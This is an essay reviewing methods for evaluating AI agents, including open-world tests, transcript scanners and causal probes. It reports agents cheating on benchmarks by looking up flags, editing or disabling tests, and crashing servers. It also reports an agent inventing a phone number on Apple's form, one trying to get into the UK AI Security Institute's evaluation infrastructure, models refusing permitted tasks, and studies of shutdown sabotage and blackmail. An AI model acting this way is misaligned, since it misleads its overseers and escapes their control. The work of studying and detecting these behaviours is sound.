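In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to study both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people help if it gets stuck on something incidental. Researchers then read the transcript closely instead of computing an average.

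Kapoor and colleagues give further reasons why benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A benchmark task has to be precise enough for automatic grading, and developers can train models on anything that precise, so scores may rise faster than general ability. An agent can also fail because of an obstacle that a person could clear for it in seconds, such as a CAPTCHA, a web test designed to keep out automated visitors. Some tasks also cost too much to run hundreds of times to get a success rate. For example, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler. Kapoor and colleagues mainly want early warning of what agents will soon do routinely, and the best performance under generous conditions is more useful for this than the average.

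Their project, CRUX, first tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. In 45 minutes it wrote a simple app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four interventions came from Apple's requirements or flaws in the setup, such as a login step that blocks automated users and a scaffold crash. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the false number only in a later round of review.

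The test cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. The agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had responded, at first every five minutes with its full context. Partway through, it changed its method without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

An outcome score would have recorded one success. It would not have shown the false phone number, which matters to anyone who might let an agent fill in official forms, or the $25, which matters to Apple because it suggests that spammers could soon submit apps by the thousand. Kapoor and colleagues warned the company four weeks before they published.

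### Agents attempt unpublished research

A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on work that is much harder to grade. It gave them the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these problems, which made them unusually well qualified to review the agents' results.

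For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credits for experiments. The team intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours and request a more readable final draft. The original authors then reviewed the two papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

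The written reviews are more informative than the grades. On the tabular question, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also recognised the agent's proposed detector as essentially other researchers' published work. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, suspected that its main measure was circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

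The agents had already received many of these objections from AI reviewing tools they consulted as they worked. But the tools listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, whereas the human experts knew which were fatal. This is probably the study's best evidence for expert judgement, though the comparison covers only two papers, both bad. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

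The transcripts showed how the agents got there. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When reviews were negative, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Some of the findings surprised the team. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Most foresaw the main weaknesses. Ten expected shortcuts such as underpowered experiments, and seven thought that if the agents failed, the cause would be poor creativity and judgement. But nine also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, and seven expected them to report results selectively. Instead, the agents handled nearly all of the engineering by themselves, and people who reviewed the model's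 raw output and code found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that such studies have too few cases. The research study rests on five runs, two of them pilots, and the app test on one. Even an agent that succeeds only one time in twenty could succeed in a single test. Kapoor and colleagues reply that one success shows that something is possible, which is enough for an early warning. This reply works for the app test but less well for the research study, where the agents failed, because a failure may come from an unsuitable scaffold or bad luck. To address this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and most of the same faults appeared. The budget problem was reversed, though, as this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two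 days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper.

Open-world evaluations are also poor for comparing models, which limits their use to a buyer choosing between two. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, the internet changes between tests, and human help makes it unclear what the agent did by itself. They recommend recording every human intervention, and they see their method as an addition to benchmarks.

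The hardest objection to answer is that the findings depend heavily on the reviewers. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be a sound expert judgement, but a reviewer who just preferred his own approach could have written the same thing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and that they may have been quicker to notice failures that fit this view. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early idea.

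Benchmark designers also use discretion, as in the test that required the name `get_annotation`, but they use it once and the same rule then applies to every model, whereas human reviewers use it again in each study. The audits and the maintainer study already used the best safeguards, which are reviewers who don't know the source and independent double labelling with a published kappa. Hiding the source is difficult when a long paper is recognisably written by an AI, but double labelling of the five failure modes that Kirgis and colleagues describe would be feasible. They instead released the expert reviews, the survey and the run logs, except for the detailed logs from the paper that was still unpublished.

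Openness also helps with a limit that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than any team can read closely, and the researchers expect that the app test's transcript still contains things they haven't found.

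## The case for having models read transcripts and people check them

A team that can't closely read one very long transcript can't read the thousands that a broad evaluation produces. Even an ordinary agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. Reading a small sample is likely to miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in one run out of 500, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing a case.

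Some researchers therefore want language models to do most of the reading. They argue that recognising a specified behaviour is much easier than performing the task, not that models read better than experts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to act coherently over thousands of steps may still be able to tell whether a passage contains, say, a refusal. People would decide what to look for and check what the models flag.

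### Building a scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on the practice of several evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and METR. It illustrates the procedure with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag.

1. State the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong in the evaluation that would make its results invalid.
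2. Prepare the data. They removed empty and incomplete runs, put the records in a standard format and checked that every model had the same number of runs on each test.
3. Explore by hand. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the failed runs. In several, the agent called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other words.
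4. Narrow the question. "Did the evaluation work?" became a question about refusals, with signs that a reader could look for, such as an explicit "I'm not able to" or a drift into irrelevant activity.
5. Write the rubric and build the scanner. The rubric had four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In a partial refusal the agent objects but still makes real progress, and in a critical one it never attempts the task.
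6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the affected tasks or comparing refusal rates between models.

The scanner read whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and noticed that it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. They rewrote the prompt to prevent this. Dubois and colleagues also advise having the scanner explain its judgment before giving a label and cite the messages that support the label, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. The rubric should include examples of what counts and what doesn't. Anyone who switches scanner models has to validate the scanner again.

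For validation, Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers passes and failures, every category in the rubric, and transcripts that the scanner did not flag. The people who label the sample should ideally not see the scanner's answers. In the example, one researcher labelled 400 transcripts. The scanner's labels matched the researcher's in 99.0% of cases, and its F1 score for refusal or no refusal was 0.998. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Its maximum is 1.)

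These figures illustrate the procedure better than they show how accurate scanners are. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. After looking at the results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and declared the challenge unsolvable, then compared the scanner with the validation set again. Because that set had helped to shape the rubric, it could no longer show how the scanner would do on new transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of human labels for the final test.

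### Inspect Scout, Docent and Transect

Dubois and colleagues built their example in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs. The tool runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel and compares their output with human labels. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists several ready-made scanners, including ones for refusals, signs that a model has detected it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. CAISI contributed ideas for the tool's design, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

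Docent, which the HAL team used, is better suited to questions that a user can't yet state precisely, such as why one model does worse than another. It combines database queries with reading by a model, groups the failures into narrower and narrower categories, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce advises users to open the reading plan, a record of the steps Docent took, and trace claims back to the cited runs. Once the user knows what to count, Docent can help turn a vague term such as "cheating" into a rubric.

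Transluce describes one such investigation on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, although both used the same scaffold. Analysis with Docent showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and Transluce attributes the lower score to these time-outs. This explanation is plausible, and running both models with a longer time limit would test it directly.

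Transect (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three, is built on Inspect Scout and is for following a single very long run. It puts labels from models on the same timeline as recorded events, such as messages from the operator, token use and the launch of sub-agents (helper agents to which the main agent delegates work). A reviewer can go from any point on the timeline to the original text.

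Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run from the CRUX research study, in which an agent worked on the tabular-data question. A model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs counted as forming hypotheses and 56 as reflecting. Reviewing and writing up the paper used about three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens attributed to the work, while coming up with solutions used about 22,000. This fits the human experts' complaint that the agents produced thorough papers with few ideas. But each output could have only one main label, so the labelling may have missed ideas that came up during other work.

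The tool also made it easier to compare the agent's paper with the human one. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in three public registries and could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. Someone should check those 18 before relying on the agent's paper, though a reference missing from the registries may still be real.

### Half of τ-Bench Airline

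Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to check the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline. The usual score on this benchmark is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of k attempts. It rewards consistency, which matters in customer service. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and succeeds in cᵢ of them, the estimate over T tasks is:

pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so each fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the recorded ones were all successes. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task has a pass^5 of C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%.

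Using results for 13 models, the team began with tasks that had a success rate below 5% across all agents and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Failures of the second kind are suspicious because a better agent should follow the airline's policy more closely, and a wrong answer key can penalise it for doing so. The team used these cases to write and refine a rubric.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rubric to failed runs, with the policy and the answer key in front of them. They were to blame the benchmark only if the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably followed the customer's request, and if a fault in the task best explained the failure. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. After checking every task by hand, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 to be faulty:

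| Fault | Tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The cabin upgrade tool changes only the price |

A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on this list. The overlap is reassuring, though the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

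Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. Some arithmetic shows where the rise came from. Over 50 tasks, 20.8% is equivalent to 50 × 0.208 = 10.4 tasks passed consistently. Over the remaining 25, 40.0% is equivalent to 10.0. The removed tasks therefore contributed only 0.4 between them, an average of 0.4/25 = 1.6%. (This doesn't mean that agents almost never passed them. An agent that passes 44% of its attempts also has a pass^5 of about 1.6%.)

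The average nearly doubled because almost the same number of passes was divided by half as many tasks. Removing 25 sound but very hard tasks would have had the same effect. Removing any 25 tasks could have raised the average to at most 10.4/25 = 41.6%, barely more than the reported figure.

The team looked for suspect tasks partly by their low success rates, so some of the rise follows from how they chose the tasks and isn't additional evidence that the tasks were faulty. Low success was still a sensible thing to look for, because a task with a wrong answer key should have a very low success rate, and the manual check found a specific fault in each task.

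The rubric also covers only failed runs, so it can't be used to find tasks that agents pass without deserving to, such as those that gave Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent its 38% score. The 40.0% figure predicts the score on a repaired benchmark only if the repaired tasks are about as hard as the other 25. It is safer to conclude that half of the benchmark provided almost no information about how consistent these agents were.

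Kirgis and colleagues wrote another rubric to measure how often agents gave in to pressure from customers. It counts a violation only if the agent grants a request after the customer has pushed for it, so it doesn't count cases where the agent mistakenly cancels right away. The order of events is only indirect evidence that the pressure caused the violation.

### UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), UK AISI examined one of its own evaluations. Nine models from two developers, identified only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

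The team read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then analysed the length and make-up of all 6,390 transcripts with ordinary software, searched for phrases, and ran a scanner based on GPT-4.1 on a small subset. They gave the scanner one message at a time because it had been less reliable with whole transcripts.

| Finding | Method | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B4 refused to do the task | Reading, message counts, phrase search | About 30% of its transcripts |
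| B5 refused, or set off a usage policy warning | Phrase search | 10% and 31% of its transcripts |
| B1, B2 and B3 gave up, or turned to the user for help or with instructions | Scanner, on ten unsolved tasks | 20–60% of their messages |
| B1, B2 and B3 often replied without using a tool | Counts of tool calls | Tool calls in under 75% of their messages |

The team could measure the worst fault without a language model. While reading, they had noticed that B4 tended to refuse. Message counts then showed that about 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this as its answer, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary, omits this case and mentions only an agent that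 refused in 10% of its attempts.

UK AISI did not measure how much these faults affected the pass rates, though it suspects B4's could have been much higher. A task counted as solved after one success in ten attempts, so refusals spread evenly over the tasks would have lowered B4's pass rate only slightly. If the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks, B4 may never have seriously attempted those tasks. The team also acknowledges that it only spot-checked the scanner's results, and that the scanner did not cover the reasoning chains or tool calls.

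UK AISI has since built a more thoroughly tested scanner for cheating, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The team revised the scanner several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on cases people had found by hand. Every model in this newer analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

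In one case, UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The agent tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. UK AISI treats the scanner's counts as lower bounds. Its staff still review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

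### CAISI's search for cheating

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how CAISI used three reviewer models to search for cheating in evaluations it had already run. Each model received the transcript, its original score, the intended solution and a rubric that listed known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for new ones. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

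CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that designers hide flags in many ways. The reviewers kept mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the benchmark's solution files and write-ups.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of runs that agents solved by cheating, and CAISI reports which models did it:

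| Benchmark | Method of cheating | Share of all runs | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code that suits only the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Several, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o |

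These are shares of all runs, so they equal the number of percentage points by which success rates would fall if CAISI counted the cases as failures. For the seven SWE-bench Verified cases, the drop over all models would be about 0.3 points. For o4-mini alone, it would be one point, since 5 of its 498 tasks were affected. On CVE-Bench, the overall drop would be 4.8 points. Hamin and Edelman present the shares as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases.

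Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess at least one flag, and none succeeded. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests, but this did not help because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. CAISI's low rates are compatible with UK AISI's finding that every model attempts to cheat, because CAISI's table covers successful cheating by older models, while UK AISI counted attempts.

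Some of this behaviour broke no stated rule. CAISI had not told agents on CVE-Bench that they had to use the specified vulnerability, or agents on Cybench that they couldn't look up the flags. CAISI deliberately defines cheating to include any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, even if the solution breaks no explicit rule.

After the search, CAISI took its coding evaluations offline and rewrote several sets of instructions. On CVE-Bench, it added the missing rule and removed an overly strict one that forbade agents to look up any additional information. Agents may now download a program's source code, because human security researchers often do. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

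### The same measurement problem, one level up

One objection is that this approach only moves the problem. Outcome scores are unreliable because automatic graders apply imperfect rules to an agent's work, and a scanner is another such grader. Using a third model to check the scanner would invite the same complaint. Kirgis and colleagues, who discuss this objection to their own position, reply that scanners don't have to be perfect to be useful, and that a scanner's job is much easier than an agent's.

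The reply is convincing for behaviour visible in the text, such as a refusal or a search for a published walkthrough. It is less convincing when the reader has to know the answer to recognise the fault. CAISI's reviewers needed the intended solutions, which don't exist for open-ended research, and METR's scanner missed the altered clock in MALT.

Human labels can be used to check a scanner without relying on another model, but people have to review the transcripts it didn't flag as well as its flags. The HAL team checked only flags, so it couldn't tell how much Docent had missed. UK AISI's test on cheating that people had already found does measure missed cases, but only for the kinds of cheating people know how to find.

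Agreement between models can't replace this check, any more than agreement between human readers can. Dubois and colleagues also warn that graders sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. In the Transect example, Claude Opus 4.7 was both the agent and the judge. Pilditch and colleagues worry that an analyst makes many choices, including the judge, the rubric and the length of text to label, and that several defensible combinations could lead to different findings. Transect stores these settings with the results so that others can examine them.

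Even a scanner that counted B4's refusals perfectly couldn't show how many tasks B4 would have solved without refusing. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making such causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. For B4, the experiment would be to find a prompt that stops the refusals and run the same tasks again.

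## The case for narrow probes that isolate a cause

The rerun of B4 would be a narrow probe. Supporters of such probes argue that a transcript shows what came before a failure, but only an intervention can establish what caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) defends a strict version of this view, arguing that labels from finished transcripts can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Cemri and colleagues, for example, found checking failures in many successful runs too. On this view, researchers who claim that an agent failed because of something earlier in the run should rerun the agent without it, or use a method that has held up against such reruns.

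Kirgis and colleagues write that only logs reveal how an agent got its result and why, but they also advise against causal claims without an experiment, which weakens their claim about why. Their survey of known faults reports that tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks on some benchmarks, a figure that came from reading failed runs. It also reports that adding missing tools often improves performance by over 10% on other benchmarks. Only this second figure measures an effect, because it came from rerunning the agents with the tools added.

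Counting labels can mislead even when every label is right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined which routes carried the successful attacks in ActBench, a safety benchmark in which hostile instructions reach the agent by various routes. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the high share alone doesn't show that agents handle such responses badly. After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, they found an odds ratio of 1.15 between the routes, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. These data therefore can't show whether the route made any difference.

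### What changes and what stays fixed

Researchers have used at least five kinds of probe on agents and the models behind them:

| Probe | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment repair | A missing tool, file or permission | Model, task, instructions, grader |
| Rewording | One instruction | Model, environment, task |
| Sub-skill test | The number of steps or the earlier answers, with plan and knowledge supplied | Model and type of step |
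| Impossible task | The tests, so that no honest solution can pass | Task description, model, tools |
| Restart | One step, or the agent's record of earlier steps | The saved state and the agent that continues from it |

### Repairing the environment

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair to InterCode, a set of beginner-level hacking challenges. GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks and succeeded 68.6% of the time. Docent grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, and many involved tools that weren't installed. The team enabled network access, installed eight system packages and six Python packages, and ran everything again. The success rate rose to 78%, which is equivalent to about seven of the 79 tasks going from never solved to always solved.

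The experiment supports the claim that the repairs together raised the score. Transluce's shorter post credits the packages alone, but the experiment can't support that because network access changed at the same time. This is enough for someone who only wants a working benchmark, but finding out which repair mattered would require testing them separately.

After the repair, the agent still failed 11 tasks in all five attempts. Meng and colleagues found that four of these tasks were broken. They restarted the agent on the other seven with hints or edits to its code, and it then solved five. One of the five shows why a plausible reading of a transcript needs testing. The agent had to find a flag hidden in a file system, which it struggled to mount. A reader could easily have blamed the failure on this, but when the team pointed the agent to a suitable tool, it mounted the file system properly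 and its solve rate didn't improve. It succeeded only after a second hint, about unused space next to a suspicious file.

Hints like this give away part of the solution, so they show how close the agent was, not how often it would succeed alone.

The same method works on undeserved successes. In a version of Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task by reading the flag in a configuration file that the designers had left exposed. Meng and colleagues deleted the flag from the tool's output, and the agent failed ten times in a row. This is good evidence that the leak produced the success, although ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% without the leak.

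### Rewording an instruction

Sometimes the suspected cause of a result is a sentence in the prompt. The AssistantBench prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the instruction lowers the accuracy of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1. These models withheld answers even when they had found the right information. Deleting the instruction and rerunning the benchmark would show how many correct answers the models had withheld and how many wrong guesses the instruction had prevented.

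The research group Palisade reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and some readers took this as a sign of a survival drive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. To test this, they built a similar environment in which the model uses a command to fetch maths problems one at a time. The third problem comes with a warning that using the command again will shut the machine down. A model that allows the shutdown can't submit its answers, which was its assigned task.

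They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted it as compliant only if it used the command at once:

| Condition | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The notice also puts shutdown above all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
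| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Under the strict definition, a model that first tried to save its work or looked at a file counted as non-compliant, so the 7% compliance rate in the first row doesn't mean that the other 93% of runs were all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

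The last row is the most useful control. If the models resisted shutdown for its own sake, they should have resisted it after the task as well, and they didn't. The difference between 84% and 100% is harder to interpret, because the clearer message also told the model to keep using the command. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed in the transcripts that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. Correcting that misunderstanding may account for some of the 16-point difference. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't end it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than theirs.

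A commenter on the post objected that an order can override a behaviour without showing what caused it. An agent that wants to finish almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and an explicit order may outweigh that reason only in this case. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task from one that avoids shutdown whatever its task. The results fit the first and give no evidence for the second, though they don't rule it out.

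I think the investigators are right about this environment, and the commenter is right that the finding doesn't travel far.

Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, even when they had no conflicting goal. A probe in the maths environment can't explain that result.

### Testing one skill alone

When an agent fails a long task, it may have planned badly, lacked some knowledge or made a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the slips by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

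Some arithmetic shows what to expect. If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Its success rate falls to s at a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p at 99% and s at 50%, H is about 69 steps. Raising p to 99.9% increases H to about 693, so a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a short test makes the longest manageable task ten times longer.

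Most of the models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, while a model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn was therefore dropping as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the influence of the model's own earlier mistakes.

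To separate the two explanations, the team rewrote the conversation history, giving models histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any decline had to come from length, and the largest models showed almost none. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in those models. Reading ordinary transcripts could not have separated them, because errors accumulate as the conversation grows.

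Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern, or they may benefit because their earlier reasoning disappears from the history. Removing the history also helped the models that don't reason.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding numbers is very different from agent work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks. They also report that earlier errors lead to later ones on three more realistic agent benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to the dictionary task.

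### Making honest success impossible

Cheating is hard to count in ordinary runs because a reviewer has to tell it apart from legitimate work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has almost certainly disobeyed the instructions.

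Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the team discarded any alteration that let either the original correct fix or an empty fix pass, which left 349 tasks. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, for which the team had no standard solutions to check against.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others used more inventive methods. One GPT-5 agent created an object that counts as equal to any piece of text.

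These rates come from tasks the agent has no honest way to pass. CAISI tested different models on the ordinary SWE-bench Verified, with the tests protected, and found successful cheating in well under 1% of runs. The two results don't conflict, because the 76% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-5's normal successes that are fraudulent.

With the impossible tasks in place, Zhong and colleagues could change other conditions and watch the cheating rate:

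| Change | Tasks | Effect on the cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 from 92% to 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less change for Claude Opus 4.1 |
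| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Close to zero, but with lower scores on the original tasks |

This is relevant to METR's belief that wording influences how often a model cheats. Wording clearly can have a huge effect. But for the same model, the effect was almost total on one set of tasks and modest on another, so these results don't provide an estimate of how much wording affects GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks.

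### Restarting from a saved state

A reader who blames one step for a failure can test the idea by going back to that step, correcting it and letting the agent continue. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for multi-agent systems. A language model reads the failed run and suggests where it went wrong. The tool then edits a message or plan at that point and reruns the system from there, keeping everything before it. This turned 18% of failures into successes on AssistantBench tasks and 28% on tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions.

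Some of these agents might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite another study in which plain reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. Their own experiment removes this effect with a placebo. The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, apply product recalls and correct the inventory. For each failed run, a second model reads the transcript and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, again with five continuations. The score is

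repair = (success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)

The software throws away explanatory text in the replacement action, so the second model can't slip the agent a set of instructions.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures by small agents. They kept only failures that recurred, and the agents recovered on their own 3.5% of the time on average. Grok 4.7 had the best score, 51.3 percentage points, though no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A single well-chosen action can therefore rescue about half of these runs. The action doesn't have to undo the original mistake. If an agent misreads the refund policy early on and pays the wrong amount 40 steps later, replacing the payment repairs the run even though the misreading remains.

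Researchers can also leave the actions unchanged and edit only what the agent sees of its past. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four such edits: correcting earlier errors, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error where there was none. In one experiment they cite, researchers presented a model's own wrong claim, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate at which the model corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

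Such edits can produce impossible situations. Suppose an airline agent has wrongly cancelled a ticket. If the experimenter deletes the cancellation from the history but leaves it in the database, the agent will find the ticket cancelled with nothing in its history to explain why. To measure the full effect of the error, the experimenter has to restart from before the cancellation or repair the database too.

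*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a smaller version of the restart. It changes the text given to the model at one decision and samples only that decision several times, because rerunning the whole task is expensive and the rerun may diverge later for unrelated reasons. This isolates the decision well but doesn't show whether a better decision would have made the task succeed.

### How many runs a probe needs

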